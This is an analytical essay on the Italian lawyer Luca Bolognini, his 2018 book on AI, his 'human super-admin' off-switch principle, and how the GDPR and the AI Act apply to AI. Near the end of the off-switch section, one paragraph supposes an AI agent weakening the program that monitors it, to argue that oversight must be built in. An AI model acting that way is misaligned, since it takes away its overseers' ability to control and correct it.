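# Luca Bolognini on AI regulation and data protection in Italy and the EU

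## Bolognini's career and the laws he writes about

Luca Bolognini (born 1979) is an Italian lawyer who specialises in data protection, the law on what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. He co-founded the law firm ICT Legal Consulting and for many years led a research centre in Rome on privacy and the use of data, the Istituto Italiano per la Privacy e la Valorizzazione dei Dati ("the Istituto"). In 2018 he published a short book on artificial intelligence, *A.I. – Artificial Insanity*, in which he argues that machines must stay subject to law made by humans. The EU laws that matter most for his views on AI are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

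Bolognini has a law degree from the University of Bologna, belongs to the Rome bar and may plead before Italy's Supreme Court, according to The Legal 500's *Luca Bolognini*, a directory profile whose text his own firm supplied. He says in *A.I. – Artificial Insanity* (2018) that his background is in administrative and constitutional law, the law of public bodies and their powers, and that he does not specialise in civil or labour law. He says this is why the book focuses more on how AI shifts power than on how it affects jobs.

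He has also advised EU research projects on ethics and privacy as an outside adviser. Rubbettino's *Bookcity Milano 2018* (2018), an event sheet from the book's publisher, mentions projects on smart cities, big data and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that collect and exchange data) under Horizon 2020, then the EU's research funding programme. He taught privacy law at the University of Teramo from 2010 to 2019 and has lectured on many master's courses since. He co-chairs the board of senior experts of Europrivacy, a scheme that certifies compliance with the GDPR.

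### The Istituto and the law firm

The Legal 500's *Avv Luca Bolognini* lists him as president of the Istituto from its founding in 2008. Federprivacy's conference programme, *Programma Privacy Day Forum 2025* (2025), still lists him as president, but Chambers' undated profile, *About Luca Bolognini*, calls him "former president and now president emeritus". He therefore probably left the post in 2025 or later.

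The Istituto's private funders are individuals, associations, law firms and multinational companies, according to University of Pavia's *Partners*, which does not name them or give amounts. The European Commission has also contributed through five Horizon 2020 projects: Privacy Flag, ANITA, NGIoT, PREVENT and PREVENT PCP. Competere's *Partners* describes the Istituto as a "research and advocacy centre funded by private subjects". Competere is a think tank that counts both the Istituto and Bolognini's law firm among its partners, and its allies include the Property Rights Alliance and the Free Market Road Show.

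Besides research and advocacy, the Istituto publishes a journal, *Diritto, Economia e Tecnologie della Privacy* ("Law, Economics and Technologies of Privacy"), which is listed in a curriculum vitae on Sapienza University of Rome's site. It also trains practitioners and keeps a register of "Masters of Data Protection". Chambers' *About Nicolò Maria Salvi* lists Salvi, a partner in Bolognini's firm, as being on that register, so the Istituto and the firm overlap in people as well as in subject.

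Bolognini and Paolo Balboni set up ICT Legal Consulting in 2011. It has offices in Milan, Rome and Bologna and in several other countries. Its data protection clients include well-known brands in fashion, banking, finance and the car industry, according to The Legal 500's *ICT Legal Consulting*. They include the carmaker Stellantis, for which the firm acted as an external data protection office in connection with a "Privacy Hotline", according to *ICT Legal Consulting* by Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers. Chambers puts Bolognini in its Band 1 for data protection in Italy. He also co-founded ICTLC SpA, a compliance consultancy in which he is a shareholder, and ICT Cyber Consulting, a cybersecurity company.

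During an attack on profiling, the sorting of people into general categories based on their data, Bolognini discloses that 80% of his work, as a corporate lawyer, is for businesses. He spends the other 20% studying how best to protect individuals, as a scholar and project adviser rather than as a lawyer. He adds that he has nothing in principle against companies that make money from personal data, and he promises some criticism of "privacy hardliners" later in the book. He says this to head off the charge that he is prejudiced against the data business.

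The GDPR and the AI Act place most of their duties on organisations, including the kind of companies that pay Bolognini's firm. When he argues that European data rules should allow room for data analysis, his preferred reading would also save his clients money and reduce their legal risk. Self-interest explains his attack on profiling much less well, since many banks and retailers profile their customers. A compliance lawyer also has some stake in complicated rules, whichever side they favour. The 80% figure is his own estimate from 2018, and his practice may have changed since.

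### Books

Most of Bolognini's books are legal commentaries for practitioners, and several are joint works. The table lists the main ones, with titles, years and publishers as given in his Legal 500 profile.

| Year | Title | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Deontologia privacy per avvocati e investigatori privati* (edited with Diego Fulco) | Giuffrè | Privacy duties of lawyers and private investigators |
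| 2016 | *Il Regolamento Privacy Europeo* | Giuffrè | Commentary on the GDPR, billed as the first in Italy |
| 2018 | *A.I. Artificial Insanity* | Rubbettino | AI, connected objects and digital rights |
| 2019, second edition 2024 | *Codice della Disciplina Privacy* (directed with Enrico Pelino) | Giuffrè Francis Lefebvre | Commentary on the GDPR and Italian privacy law |
| 2021 | *Privacy e libero mercato digitale* | Giuffrè Francis Lefebvre | How data protection interacts with other market rules |
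| 2022 | *L'Arte della Privacy* (*The Art of Privacy*) | Rubbettino | Metaphors for compliance and non-compliance |
| 2023 | *Digital Services Act e Digital Markets Act* (directed with Pelino and Marco Scialdone) | Giuffrè Francis Lefebvre | The EU's laws on online platforms |
| 2023 | *Diritto Dipinto* (*Painted Privacy*, 2024) | Rubbettino | Legal art in the "all digital" era |
| 2024 | *Privacy e diritto dei dati sanitari* (edited with S. Zipponi) | Giuffrè Francis Lefebvre | Health data and the European Health Data Space |

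Other sources confirm parts of the list. IULM University's *Fulco Diego* confirms the 2009 volume and its two editors. Bolognini's own extract from the AI book dates its publication, in Italian and English, to 12 July 2018, but CPDP, an annual conference on privacy and data protection, dates it to 2019. The Italian edition is *Follia artificiale*. Diocesi di Cremona's *Intelligenza artificiale tra privacy e algoritmi equilibrio difficile ma necessario* (2019) gives its subtitle with the word "resistenza" (resistance), where the English has the milder "resilience". CPDP lists the book with *The Art of Privacy* and *Painted Privacy* as "lateral thinking books", separate from the legal volumes.

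The list runs to 2024, but no book on it after 2018 has AI as its main subject. The closest to a later AI publication is a report from a discussion of a Turkish AI law. A list of events at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, includes Bolognini among the speakers at that discussion, but this does not establish that he wrote any of the report. He does discuss the AI Act in a 2025 guide to Italian data protection law, which he wrote with three colleagues from his firm.

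### The GDPR

Under the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, as well as customer numbers and internet addresses that someone can link to an individual. Text copied from the web to train an AI model almost always contains personal data.

The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, such as a cloud host, handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the principle of accountability, as Bolognini explains it, whoever decides whether, why and how to use other people's data is responsible for what happens to that data and must be able to prove to the authorities that the use was proper.

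Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases: consent, the performance of a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interest. Some kinds of data, such as health records and political opinions, need a further justification.

Legitimate interest is the most flexible of the six legal bases. It lets a controller use data without consent if it has a lawful aim, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the aim. The controller weighs the aim against those rights first, a regulator or court can do so again later, and the people concerned have a right to object. Legitimate interest is important for AI because a developer that copies millions of web pages has no practical way to ask everyone named in them for consent.

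The regulation also applies to companies outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. In 2018, Bolognini doubted that this would work except "on paper". He asked whether Europe would "send in the fighter jets" if a company were based in Indonesia and that country refused to cooperate.

### The Garante and the one-stop shop

Each EU country has at least one independent authority to enforce the GDPR. Italy's is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), or Italian Data Protection Authority in English. It started work in 1997, and Parliament elects its four board members for seven-year terms. It can require those who handle data to take certain measures, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*. Under the GDPR it can also demand information, restrict or ban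 a use of data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Garante lacks the power to cut off access from Italy to "nudification" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, asked for that power in his annual report to Parliament on 2 July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* quotes him as saying that the aim is to stop images from spreading before the damage becomes irreparable. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported the same day that Parliament had not replaced Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante who had resigned almost six months earlier.

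Under the one-stop shop, when a company uses data across several EU countries, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. Other national authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the authorities, settles disputes. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national regulator may act against it, as the Garante did over ChatGPT in 2023.

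National authorities are still working out how to run cross-border cases. At a meeting in Dublin in July 2026, the Board planned workshops on enforcement procedure, partly to prepare for a new EU regulation on the subject. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the authorities are also seeing more complaints, partly because of the spread of AI, and think new legislation may be needed to deal with them.

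### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. It bans a few practices, such as subliminal manipulation. It allows high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, on strict conditions that include data quality, documentation and human oversight. The main duty for limited-risk systems such as chatbots is transparency, which means people must know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems carry almost no new duties.

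General-purpose AI models have separate rules, because a model that can write, translate and program has no single use to classify. Their developers must document the models, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents.

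The AI Act and the GDPR define different roles. The AI Act distinguishes mainly between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program is a deployer under the AI Act and will usually also be the controller of its patients' data under the GDPR, with separate duties under each law.

Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, set out the staggered timetable in the act as adopted. The bans were to apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after a year, and the rules for AI built into other regulated products after three years. They give the starting date as 10 August 2024, but it was 1 August. They argue that the GDPR continues to apply in full to AI, and point to its transparency duties, its right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, and the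 impact assessment that a controller must carry out before a risky use of data. In their view, these provisions are already suited to protecting people when organisations use AI tools.

Italy supplements the GDPR with its privacy code, a 2003 decree that has been amended many times, and the AI Act with Law 132/2025. ANCI Marche (2026), the association of municipalities in the Marche region, presented the four texts together in June 2026 and acknowledged that they are not easy for private companies and public offices to navigate. By then the European Commission had also proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a regulation that would simplify parts of the GDPR and the AI Act.

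## "Follia artificiale" and the case for keeping machines under human law

Bolognini's 2018 book, *Follia artificiale* (*A.I. – Artificial Insanity*), came out nearly three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. He wrote it for general readers and filled it with jokes. The publisher describes it as "politically incorrect" and promises that it takes only a few hours to read. But he argues seriously that people should never live under rules made by machines, and that a human must always be able to switch a machine off. He calls this the "rule of human law".

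He makes the case in a chapter on intelligent objects and another on war. Put in order, Bolognini's argument runs roughly like this:

1. An algorithm that opens a door or sets a dose of medicine enforces a rule, as the law does.
2. The law assumes that there are human beings behind every body it can hold liable.
3. Autonomous objects break that assumption, because they can act on the world without any human having made the decision.
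4. Humans must therefore make all public law, and every AI system must have an off switch that only humans control.

### Artificial insanity

Bolognini starts from the Internet of Things, imagining that within a few years almost every object, from forks and pillows to catheters, will process data and communicate with other objects and with people. Some will have their own computing power, and others will rely on distant data centres. He first uses "artificial insanity" to mean that such objects might "go haywire" under the complexity of their own calculations. Most of his examples are comic, such as a neurotic refrigerator and a love-struck machine, but in a serious one an insulin device kills a patient with a double dose because its AI has run amok, muddled the data or, he suggests, is sulking.

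He finds this prospect more frightening than artificial intelligence itself, since he thinks people can control machines as long as the machines are rational. The one real incident he mentions does not support him, as he partly admits. In 2017 newspapers reported that two Facebook chatbots had invented a language and that researchers had shut them down. Bolognini says the bots had apparently just stalled because of a bug. In fact, Facebook's researchers had trained them to negotiate and had rewarded them for good deals but not for keeping to normal English. The bots drifted into a repetitive shorthand because of this training, not because of a whim or a breakdown.

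In the chapter on war, Bolognini has almost the opposite fear. He discusses a 2017 open letter in which more than a hundred AI specialists, including Elon Musk, urged the United Nations to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. A robot soldier needs no rest, he says, and because it relies on neural networks, its decisions are predictable only in terms of probability. It also feels no pain, so it has no fear or conscience. He believes conscience has more than once prevented even worse destruction in war, though he grants that nobody can know how many lives it has saved.

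Bolognini notices that he has warned against both moody machines and unfeeling ones. He replies that robots will probably come to have emotions, but that these will be inhuman and therefore less attentive to what people need. This is a fair answer about feelings, since a machine could be both moody and pitiless, but it leaves his view of reason unsettled. Early in the book he says that rational machines are controllable, but by the end he says that the perfection of abstract calculation is closer to insanity than human imperfection is. If the later view is right, a machine can be perfectly rational and still be out of control. That view fits the Facebook bots better, and it calls for different precautions. Repeated testing may expose an erratic machine, but a machine that reliably pursues a badly chosen goal can pass any test of consistency.

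The title refers to people as well as machines. In an interview with the Catholic news agency AgenSIR, which appears in Diocesi di Cremona's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2019), Bolognini explained that he had wanted to study how people go astray when they deal with AI, as well as how AI itself goes wrong. His November 2018 talk about the book at the Milan stock exchange was called "Robots too human, humans too artificial", according to the event sheet, Rubbettino's *Robot troppo umani, umani troppo artificiali* (2018).

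Bolognini supports his fear of cold calculation with a historical claim, that the worst war crimes came less from rage, envy or greed than from "hyper-rationalisations", in which people treated abstract formulas as rules for society. He applies this to Nazism, to extremist ideologies in general and to holy war. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman made the related argument that modern bureaucracy and planning made the genocide possible. Other scholars give more weight to hatred, fear and group pressure. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), a study of a German police battalion that shot Jews in Poland, the historian Christopher Browning stressed conformity and deference to authority. The Rwandan genocide, which Bolognini includes among the century's horrors, also fits his argument poorly, since many of the killers attacked neighbours with machetes after months of hate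 propaganda. Classification still played a part there, because identity cards that recorded ethnicity helped the killers find their victims.

The history he cites is a problem for his own principle, whichever account of atrocity is correct. The people who committed these crimes were human, and human legislators wrote the Nuremberg Laws, so human authorship doesn't make a law humane. He concedes in his chapter on profiling that human wickedness is at odds with his arguments against AI. A better reason to insist on human authorship is that people can vote out, sue or prosecute other people.

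### Algorithms as rules

Bolognini draws on three people to argue that algorithms work like laws. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law", meaning that the design of software limits what people can do, much as legislation does. Carlo Blengino, a criminal defence lawyer from Turin, spoke to Bolognini of "auto-installing rules", which take effect without anyone enacting them. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate physical force. Bolognini thinks intelligent objects make this definition obsolete. He suggests that an algorithm that keeps a door shut is using force to uphold an order of its own.

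Software is comparable to law in its effects, and it can be stricter, because people can break an ordinary law and argue about it afterwards. In a later book, *El Arte de la Privacidad*, Bolognini (2022) describes a driver who breaks the speed limit in a medical emergency. The driver may have a good defence, even though a speed camera records only the offence. If the car's software will not exceed the limit, the driver cannot speed in the first place, even with a good reason.

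His use of Weber is less convincing. Weber was writing about *legitimate* force, and a lock isn't legitimate just because it works. Bolognini suggests that the algorithm's force is legitimate because it upholds an order the algorithm helped create, which is circular. The state also still has final authority over locks. Owners have always locked doors with its permission, and if a smart lock shuts a tenant out, a court can order the landlord to open the door.

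Bolognini's argument about tax is stronger. Tax authorities use algorithms to flag people who seem to spend more than their declared income allows. He dislikes this because he thinks people should be free to spend their money in unusual ways. But as long as humans design the algorithm, under laws passed by a human parliament, taxpayers can at least object to the criteria somebody chose. He asks what happens when "something" rather than "someone" programs the algorithm. A taxpayer could still challenge the authority that acted on the result, but the authority might be unable to explain why the system picked that person, and an appeal is of little use without reasons to contest. He therefore wants constitutions to require that public bodies' algorithms be transparent and accountable.

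### Who answers for an autonomous object

Bolognini points out that although a limited company is not a human being, humans still vote at its board meetings. He challenges readers to try fining an intelligent object. He also argues that it is an illusion that there will always be an owner to answer for what an object does. Even where humans are involved, there may be too many of them, because different companies design, build, distribute and maintain a connected device and process its data. He suggests that it would be hard to work out which of them is liable.

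His most elaborate example is a company or political party with no human management. The founders set it up before a notary, with a statute providing that after their first decision, an algorithm attached to the deed will make all the others. He thinks such bodies could direct themselves and perhaps even reproduce, and he says at least one Italian political movement, which he does not name, seems attracted to the idea.

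The example shows that the law has more control than he acknowledges. The algorithm can run the company only if company law recognises the clause, and legislators can refuse to recognise it. They can also require every company to have human directors who are liable for what it does. The danger he describes would arise because humans chose to permit such companies or failed to forbid them.

Similarly, the law often makes people pay for damage whether or not they decided anything. Under the Italian civil code, the owner of an animal is liable for the harm it does, even if it has escaped, unless the owner can prove that an unforeseeable event caused the harm. Bolognini mentions a "zoological" school of lawyers who would treat self-driving cars in the same way. EU law has also made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault since the 1980s. A new directive, which applies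 to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly extends this to software. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The family of Bolognini's insulin patient would still have to show that the device was defective, which may be hard, but they would not have to find the person who made the fatal decision.

He half accepts this. He calls liability for self-driving car accidents a "trifling" matter that tighter compulsory insurance could handle, but a few pages later he despairs of holding anyone liable for autonomous objects. The two positions are compatible if the first is about compensation and the second about power. Insurance pays the victim, but it does not explain the decision, change the rule behind it or give anyone a say in the next one. But if he means this, he overstates the problem when he says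 that objects leave nobody to hold accountable. The law can make someone liable for the damage, and usually does, but it is harder to ensure that this person understands and controls the system.

### Legal personality for robots

Making the machine itself liable would be one way to fill a gap in liability. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. In the 2019 interview with Diocesi di Cremona, Bolognini called this a grave mistake for humanity. He said that making a non-human object answerable in law would give it a share of "sovereignty", and that humans could then become subject to its choices.

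This doesn't follow from legal personality alone. Companies and foundations have it, and they can own property, sign contracts and be sued without governing anyone. Legislators could give a robot much less than that. A more practical reason to refuse is that a manufacturer could shift liability onto a robot that owned nothing, and the people it injured could then sue the robot but get no compensation from it.

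By 2022 he had moved some way from this refusal. In *El Arte de la Privacidad*, the Spanish edition of *L'Arte della Privacy*, Bolognini reasons that responsibility requires someone who can gain or lose by their actions. In his view, a machine can calculate that losing money is bad without being alive. He therefore thinks it might be easy to make AI civilly liable, at least at an elementary level, and imagines telling an algorithm that a fine or damages will come out of its cryptocurrency wallet. But he sees no sense in criminal penalties for something without emotions or thoughts, which could not fear prison or miss the people it loved.

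The wallet is hard to reconcile with the interview because Bolognini doesn't say who owns the money in it. If the algorithm does, then it can own property and owe debts, which is much of what legal personality consists of, and this contradicts what he said in 2019. If a company owns the money, then the company is paying through the algorithm, and a human organisation remains liable, as his principle requires.

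Bolognini leaves the question of rights for machines open. He writes that calling them alive today would be "delirious", but he can imagine objects complex enough to feel shame, pain or love, and asks whether people would then have scruples about how they treated such objects. For now he classes AI as still life, which in Italian and Spanish is literally "dead nature". He thinks it is more urgent to prevent algorithms from replacing or enslaving human beings. In the same chapter, he applies his view on responsibility to art. He can admire a work by an artist as secretive as Banksy because he knows that a human being is answerable for it, but he gets no such pleasure from a picture generated by an algorithm.

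### Algorithms as employers

In 2018 Bolognini forecast that algorithms would replace employers more than employees. He based this on his experience as a lawyer and gave no figures. Workers, he wrote, would struggle to assert their rights and union demands against automated managers, and inspections would become mathematical, imperceptible and active by default. When he described the idea to some "radical comrades", libertarian friends who campaign against state power, they accused him of wanting to smash machines. He answered that the machines of the industrial revolution replaced manual work, whereas AI replaces "our thoughts, rules and volition".

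Taken literally, the forecast is doubtful. Employers owe wages under a contract and can be taken to court, which is not true of software that draws up the rota. Software does replace part of managers' work, such as assigning tasks and rating performance. The forecast looks good if "employers" is changed to "managers", and European legislators have since addressed the problem. A 2024 EU directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The AI Act classifies systems that hire, monitor or dismiss workers as high-risk. But neither law is evidence that managers are losing more jobs than the people they manage, which is the comparison he made.

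### The human super-admin

Bolognini begins his case for the off switch with his youngest daughter's Wi-Fi doll, Matteo, which imitated the needs of a newborn. One evening at a country house near Bologna, it began to scream, and nobody in the family could stop it because it had no off button and the battery was sealed inside. He finally carried it into the woods, and by morning the battery was dead.

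From this he draws the idea of the human super-admin. In computing, an administrator sets up a system and decides what others may do with it. The super-admin stands above all other administrators and can trace the code to its source and shut the machine down. Bolognini wants every robot and every form of AI to have at least one human super-admin and no artificial one. The super-admin must also obey human law. He compares this with the rule of law, under which even a king must obey it. He says people got rid of the Sun King and later dictators and should not now build robotic ones.

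He states the principle in a narrow form and a broad one. The narrow form, that no public law should come from an algorithm, is workable, but it leaves open whether a parliament may pass a bill that an AI system has drafted. If members read, amend and vote on the text, they are still accountable for it as its authors. The broad form is that people should not submit to any automated and artificially created rules, decisions or codes. Read literally, this would rule out a spam filter that has learned for itself which messages to block.

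Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, contains a counterpart to the off switch. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

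| | Bolognini's proposal (2018) | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Every robot and form of AI | High-risk AI systems |
| Main power | Switching the machine on or off | Understanding, overriding and stopping the system |
| Who holds it | At least one human super-admin, never a machine | People whom the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it |
| Military AI | Covered | Outside the act if the use is exclusively military |

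Article 14 is narrower in scope, and the military exclusion leaves out the robots that worry him most in the chapter on war. In other ways it is an improvement. The words "safe state" matter for his insulin example, because a patient who depends on a device may be harmed if it simply stops. A double dose could also cause harm before anyone reached the button, so the device needs a fixed upper limit on the dose as well. He notes a similar point about speed in the open letter on weapons, that humans might have no time even to understand what was happening.

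A super-admin also needs to know when to intervene. Bolognini assumes this person can trace the code back to its source, but he also says that neural networks are only probabilistically predictable. Much of what such a network does depends on numerical values it acquired in training, so reading the program will not reveal the reasons for a particular output. Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, links AI's autonomy to opacity and to the difficulty of attributing responsibility, and describes a turn to "lifecycle oversight", meaning supervision throughout a system's life.

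When an object's intelligence is in a distant data centre, the person with final authority over it, the super-admin, probably works for the company that runs it. The owner may be able to unplug the object but not change the system behind it. Bolognini answers that human law binds the super-admin too. That helps only where a court or regulator can enforce the law against the company, and he doubts that European authorities can always do so abroad.

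Matteo was an easy case because the doll, which Bolognini calls an example of "advanced artificial stupidity", could not resist being carried into the woods. A more capable system might interfere with the controls. For example, if a company lets an AI agent edit the software on its computers, including the program that monitors the agent, the agent could weaken the monitoring. A human super-admin whose authority exists only in a statute or a compliance file would not stop it. That authority has to be built into the system in a form the system cannot change, and someone has to keep checking that it still works.

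## How data protection law and the AI Act should apply to AI

An off switch does little to protect people from a system that does what its owner wants, such as software that sorts people into groups so that someone can treat the groups differently. In a chapter of *A.I. – Artificial Insanity* on this danger, Bolognini calls for stricter law. In 2019, however, he warned that a rigid reading of the GDPR could outlaw big data analysis altogether. Whether these positions are compatible depends on which uses of data the law should stop.

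### Dossiering and profiling

Bolognini divides profiling, as people usually understand it, into two phases. In the first, which he calls dossiering, someone gathers information about a target, such as the users of a website. In the second, which is profiling in the strict sense, they assign each person to a general category, such as blondes, chess players or Swedes. Dossiering is risky because the collector may learn too much about someone. He thinks the second phase is worse because it reduces a unique person to a type, and it is much easier to violate the rights of a "less human" category than those of a complete individual.

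His main evidence is that the Nazi camps marked prisoners with coloured triangles and letters for religion, politics, sexuality and nationality. He believes Europe has data protection law more because of the memory of such crimes than because of the needs of the single market. But the same history gives as much reason to fear the compiling of dossiers. Dutch municipalities recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons before the German invasion, and the occupiers then used those registers to find Jews.

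The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things like their health, work performance, preferences or movements. Bolognini writes that he "nearly fell off" his chair when he read this. He objects that sorting need not be automated, that the wording is circular, and that the list of examples is so long it amounts to "whatever". He thinks the definition describes dossiering. He has some support for his narrower sense of profiling, since a 2010 Council of Europe recommendation defined it as applying the profile of a category to an individual. But the GDPR's definition doesn't describe dossiering either, because collecting data doesn't meet it unless someone also uses the data to evaluate a person.

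Bolognini's own example of air fares shows that the wider definition protects more people. A website offers two people the same ticket at the same time for different prices, because it has tracked their behaviour and concluded that one is a big spender and the other is poor, mean or modest in his tastes. Bolognini says this is closer to dossiering, since the site sets the price from a file on each buyer rather than from a category. A law that covered only his strict kind of profiling might therefore miss it, whereas the GDPR's definition covers any attempt to predict what each buyer will pay. The example was hypothetical, and a European Commission study in the same year found personalised prices in only about 6% of its comparisons, with differences typically under 2%.

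He also worries about advertising that imitates its reader's tone. For example, two people who love sports cars might see an advertisement for the same car, one in a gruff, aggressive tone and the other in a gentle one, because software has studied how each of them writes. He calls this "digital circumvention", probably after *circonvenzione*, the Italian offence of exploiting a vulnerable person. In 2018 an advertiser would have had to write each version or build templates for it, but a language model can now write one for every reader at very little cost.

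Bolognini expects readers to object that companies only want to make money and that democratic governments only want to keep order. He has three replies:

- Companies and democratic governments make mistakes, including discriminatory ones, which is why courts and independent authorities exist.
- Private databases do not necessarily stay private, because many governments can demand access to them, and not always through a judge.
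- History is not over, and a peaceful country could quickly become "hell on earth".

The points about government access and political change are the most persuasive, but they don't support his ranking. A future government that got hold of a company's files could do its own sorting, so both points are at least as much a reason to limit what companies collect and how long they keep it. He also doesn't want to ban profiling. He accepts that it can help prevent terrorist attacks, and asks for both more security and more privacy.

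### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A chapter by Bolognini's firm in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) sets out three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which for contract and consent include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

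Bolognini credits such rules with sparing Europe "robot-judges", but says they are not enough because the protection does not apply in many areas of public power, including tax inspections, public safety, defence and criminal investigations. He says the same of Article 11 of the separate EU directive on police data. He is largely right about the gap, because national law can authorise automated decisions and restrict people's rights for such purposes. But he omits the police directive's important ban on profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion.

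Private companies also have some leeway. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held that a credit score is an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The buyer of the more expensive air ticket still gets little help. European regulators suggest in their guidance that a personalised price has a significant effect if it is high enough to shut someone out, which a slightly higher fare wouldn't do. Since 2022, consumer law has at least required online sellers to tell buyers when software has personalised a price.

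The gaps on the public side are one reason Bolognini wants constitutional rules for public bodies' algorithms. He points out that the Italian constitution already has detailed rules on personal liberty, the home, private correspondence and free expression. He welcomes a 2017 ruling against a ministry's opaque algorithm as a start.

Judges have since gone further without a constitutional amendment. In December 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on software that the education ministry had used to place teachers. It held that people must be able to find out how such an algorithm works, that it cannot be the only basis for the decision, and that it must not discriminate. An amendment would still be harder to undo than an ordinary law, because changing the constitution takes two votes in each chamber at least three months apart, but it would not stop a government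 that ignored the constitution.

### Strict law and rigid readings

In the 2019 interview published by Diocesi di Cremona, Bolognini predicted that data protection law would increasingly become the "law of artificial intelligence", because it governs the data that intelligent systems process. He called the GDPR a first step, but not an entirely adequate one. He said authorities could lose touch with reality and outlaw any big data analysis if they read some of its principles too rigidly or bureaucratically. He considered legal "fundamentalism" that blocks research and free enterprise to be as dangerous as denying privacy.

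He did not name the principles, but he probably meant purpose limitation, which bars organisations from reusing data for an incompatible purpose, and data minimisation, which limits them to the data they need. Big data analysis often conflicts with both, because analysts gather a great deal of data first and look for uses later. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky had argued in 2017 that the GDPR was incompatible with big data for similar reasons.

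The two positions are compatible if the law separates finding a pattern from using it on a person. A hospital might study a million records to learn which patients react badly to a drug, and publish only the overall result, without any decision being made about the people in the records. An insurer that uses the same result to raise certain customers' premiums is sorting people in the way Bolognini fears. Lawmakers could regulate the insurer strictly while giving the hospital plenty of freedom.

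This doesn't help much when the purpose of the analysis is to sort people. Lenders, insurers and advertisers mostly study data to treat people differently, and Bolognini wants to protect both those people and the freedom to do business. In the interview he said Europe needed a formula to balance the two, but admitted, "I don't have the answer".

### Training a model on scraped web pages

Training an AI model on personal data is a hard case for either position, because the developer wants patterns in language rather than facts about particular people, but copies those facts anyway. IEP Bocconi's *Generative AI and the rediscovery of the legitimate interest clause* recounts that in April 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to use consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis for training, instead of its contract with users. Developers could therefore rely on legitimate interest in principle,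 but they still needed to know how to justify it.

The Irish data protection authority put that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). It also asked when a model counts as anonymous, and what happens if the developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB (2024) replied in Opinion 28/2024 with a three-step test. Suppose an Italian company copies 100 million public web pages to train a chatbot. One of them is a forum post from 2012 in which a woman, under her full name, asks for advice about her debts.

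1. **Interest.** The company needs an aim that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot that answers questions in Italian would qualify, but storing text in case it is useful one day would be too speculative. The aim can be commercial, as the Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024.
2. **Necessity.** The training must serve the aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The company probably needs a lot of Italian text, but it doesn't obviously need the woman's name. If it could get a good chatbot after removing names and phone numbers, or with fewer pages, it should do so.
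3. **Balancing.** The company must weigh its interest against the woman's rights, including how much harm she might suffer and what she could reasonably expect. Her post was public, but that does not settle the matter, since hardly anyone who wrote on a forum in 2012 expected to help train a chatbot.

The company can improve its position at the last step by adding safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires. It could skip websites that object to scraping, leave time between collection and training for people to object, and filter private details out of the chatbot's answers. With these measures it would have a reasonable case, though it would probably fail if the chatbot revealed the woman's debts to anyone who typed her name.

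If she had written about an illness, the company would also need an exception to the GDPR's ban on using health data. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It might apply to her own post, but not to one her sister wrote about her, and nobody can check 100 million pages by hand. The Board left sensitive data out of the opinion.

A trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to delete the data or even the model. Another company that wants to use the model should first check how the developer trained it.

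This test is flexible enough to resolve much of Bolognini's complaint about rigid readings. Its weakness is that the developer weighs the interests first, and the woman will probably never hear about it. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta could notify its users and offer them a way to object, but a company that scrapes an old forum usually has no way to contact the people who wrote there.

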